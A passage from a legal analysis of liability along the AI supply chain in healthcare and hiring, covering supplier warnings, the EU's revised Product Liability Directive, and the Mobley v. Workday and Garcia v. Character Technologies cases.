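|---|---|
| Warned Epic about this fault, and had good reason to think Epic would tell hospitals | Strong |
| Warned Epic, but knew that Epic never passed on such warnings | Weak, because a supplier can't ignore signs that a warning will go no further |
| Warned nobody, because Epic is an expert company | Weak, unless Epic knew or should have known about this particular fault |
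| Never tested for the fault | None under this rule, but OpenAI could argue that nobody could have known about the fault |

Epic knows a great deal about language models, as Johns-Manville did about asbestos, but it can't learn from general expertise what OpenAI found in an unpublished test of one version. OpenAI would therefore be unwise to rely on Epic's size and skill in place of a warning. It also has good reason to put the warning in writing, because under the rule it would have to prove its defence in court.

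Epic also has a commercial reason not to pass on a warning about chest pain, because it could make its drafting tool harder to sell. The Restatement recognises this kind of incentive as a reason to doubt that an intermediary will pass a warning on. But OpenAI often doesn't know which hospitals use its models, which makes it more reasonable to rely on Epic to warn them.

The next link is between Epic and the clinician. If a triage tool is a medical device, Epic might argue that it only had to warn the doctor. But a doctor is much less able to judge a model than a drug. A drug has the same composition every time, and the doctor chooses it for a particular patient using a label that reports its trial results. A clinician who opens a draft reply didn't choose the model, can't see the prompt and may not know that the version changed last week.

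The reasoning behind the rule partly holds for drafting, because the clinician can still judge whether the medical advice in a draft is sound. It holds less well in practice, because many physicians missed serious errors in the simulation of AI-drafted replies. It mostly fails for a triage score, because medical training doesn't help a nurse or doctor work out why the software produced a 3. A court that applied the rule to such a score would protect the vendor by assuming that the clinician knew what only the vendor knew.

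Epic would also have to get its warning to the clinician. A document that only the hospital's purchasing department can open probably would not meet that requirement.

### When the developer's terms forbid the use

Many model developers publish lists of forbidden uses. Suppose OpenAI's terms prohibited emergency triage and Epic sold a triage tool anyway. The ban would help OpenAI most if OpenAI didn't know about the tool. Under the component parts rule, which *Webb* also describes, a supplier doesn't have to warn a sophisticated buyer, or that buyer's customers, that its component is unsuitable for the buyer's special purpose. A company that sells a general language model can't study every product someone might build with it.

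The ban would help OpenAI much less if the model itself had a dangerous fault, or if OpenAI had helped to build the triage tool. The ban would also be a poor warning, because Epic couldn't learn from "Do not use for triage" that the model plays down chest pain. Epic may need to know that even for a drafting tool, which the terms allow. The patient never agreed to the terms and has probably never seen them.

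### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for patients to sue over software. A patient must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

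The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. A language model inside Epic's triage tool would very probably count as a component, so a Dutch patient could sue Epic, OpenAI or both, and recover the full amount from either. OpenAI would have a defence if the fault lay in the design of Epic's product, for example in a standing prompt that told the model to leave out emergency advice.

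The directive has no equivalent of the *Webb* defence. If a defective model and another company's failure to act both contribute to an injury, that failure doesn't reduce what the model's developer owes the patient. OpenAI might recover some of the money from Epic afterwards, but Epic's failure to pass on a warning would not excuse OpenAI from compensating the patient.

Missing warnings can make a product defective, because courts must consider its labelling and instructions. But a vendor can't make an unsafe product safe in law just by listing everything that might go wrong. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a sepsis alert, failed to do so. Nobody can expect a sepsis alert to catch every case, but a hospital and its patients can expect it to catch more than a third if the vendor has led them to believe it will.

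The directive also helps patients get information. If a patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, a patient could argue that a triage tool with no accuracy figures in its instructions did not meet such a requirement.

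Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital can't use it to recover its own losses from Epic. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not discrimination or a refused loan. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI in fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

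Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. A patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the national law, because a directive alone generally doesn't give one private party rights against another. Products put on the market before that date stay under the 1985 law, which didn't mention software.

### Two American cases about the middle of the chain

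Derek Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers he applied to, in the most important US test of whether a software vendor is liable for decisions that its customers appear to make. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

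US discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates. A company that sells a spreadsheet isn't an agent, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. On that reasoning, the developer of a general language model inside Workday's software might be more like the spreadsheet company than like Workday.

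Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly sold a tool that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college, while the employers who used it had no idea. The lawyer agreed that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew what the tool did. It seemed to Judge Lin that nobody would be liable if the vendor couldn't be liable as an agent.

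The other case concerns a supplier further up the chain. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs an app of chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had once worked. Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida found that Garcia had alleged enough to sue Google as the maker of a component. She alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, along with computing services the app couldn't have existed without. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. The developer of an open model might try to use that distinction, although a vendor that downloads the finished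 model is using the developer's own technology rather than something similar.

The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. To show knowledge, Garcia cited research by Google's own employees on the dangers of its models. This use of the research is reasonable, but like a strict duty to report findings, it could reward companies that look for fewer dangers. Under *Webb*, a supplier must warn about dangers it could have known about as well as those it knew about, which partly corrects for this.

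Google's computing services also counted against it because they were tailored to Character Technologies' needs. A developer that helps a vendor adapt and test a model could therefore face more risk than one that sells access without asking questions, even though the help may make the product safer.

| | *Mobley* | *Garcia* |
|---|---|---|
| What the court allowed to proceed | Claims that Workday, as the employers' agent, used tools that disadvantaged applicants by race, age or disability | Claims against Google as a component maker and for aiding Character Technologies |
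| What the court rejected | Claims of intentional discrimination, and the theory that Workday is an employment agency | Character Technologies' argument that product liability can't apply because the app is software |
| What remains undecided | Whether the tools discriminated against anyone | Whether the app was defective, and whether Google was responsible |
| Latest status | Hearing on 9 March 2027 on whether applicants can sue as a group | Settled in January 2026 |

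Both courts made these rulings before trial and had to assume that the allegations were true. Another court could disagree with the *Garcia* ruling on software, which is described in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Futurism reported that Google denied creating, designing or managing the app "or any component part of it."

*Mobley* has expanded since 2024. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims under California law from applicants outside the state, and a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a sign of disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

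### Does liability make disclosure rules unnecessary?

There is a serious argument that liability can replace disclosure rules. If Epic has to pay for the injuries its tools cause, it will test them and warn hospitals whenever that costs less than paying. Regulators don't have to write a list of 31 fields to disclose, and Epic can decide which warnings are worth giving, since it knows its product better than a regulator does.

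The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that this argument fails if injured people often don't sue. Suppose a fault in a triage tool will injure ten patients, each of whom could win $100,000, and Epic could prevent the injuries by spending $300,000 on tests and warnings. If all ten would sue, Epic saves $700,000 by acting. If only two would, it expects to pay $200,000 and saves $100,000 by doing nothing. Epic has a financial reason to act only if more than three of the ten would sue.

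Patients may not know that AI played a part in their care. A patient who waited too long in an emergency department may never learn that software gave her a low score. A patient who got bad advice by message may see only a reply from her doctor, with no mention of AI. If she sues, she will probably sue the doctor or the hospital, who may know little more about the model than she does.

*Mobley* shows the difficulty on a large scale. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case, and each must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday now wants to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence the features did this to the overwhelming majority of them. Workday may be right, because each employer decides whether to switch the features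 on. Among the employers in the applicants' statements, 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. A simple notice telling each applicant whether the features were used would have helped people with a real claim and spared Workday many of the other claims.

Lawsuits bring out information, but it can take years. Workday disclosed in filings in November 2026, more than three years after Mobley sued, that two companies had built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. The EU's new disclosure orders could work faster, but a patient still needs a plausible case to get one.

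Hospitals need the information when they choose an alert threshold, before they have suffered an injury or have anyone to sue. If Epic doesn't disclose a fault it knows about, a hospital might later have a contract claim, depending on what the contract promised, but by then it will have already used the tool on patients.

The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues that strict liability (liability without fault) could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm, because courts see the injuries and not the benefits. For example, a family can sue over a case that a sepsis alert missed, while the patients it saved may not know that it helped them. This argument is stronger against strict liability than against disclosure, since a vendor can disclose a flaw without having to pay for every injury.

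Liability and disclosure also depend on each other. A vendor's written list of known risks helps a hospital prevent some injuries, and it gives a patient evidence if the vendor left out a risk it knew about. When ONC's repeal takes effect, US hospitals and patients will both lose that source of evidence.

A settlement can leave people outside the case uninformed. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court documents did not disclose the terms of the *Garcia* agreement or of similar ones in Colorado, New York and Texas. The families may have received fair compensation, but a company building its own product on a language model can't learn from those documents what went wrong.
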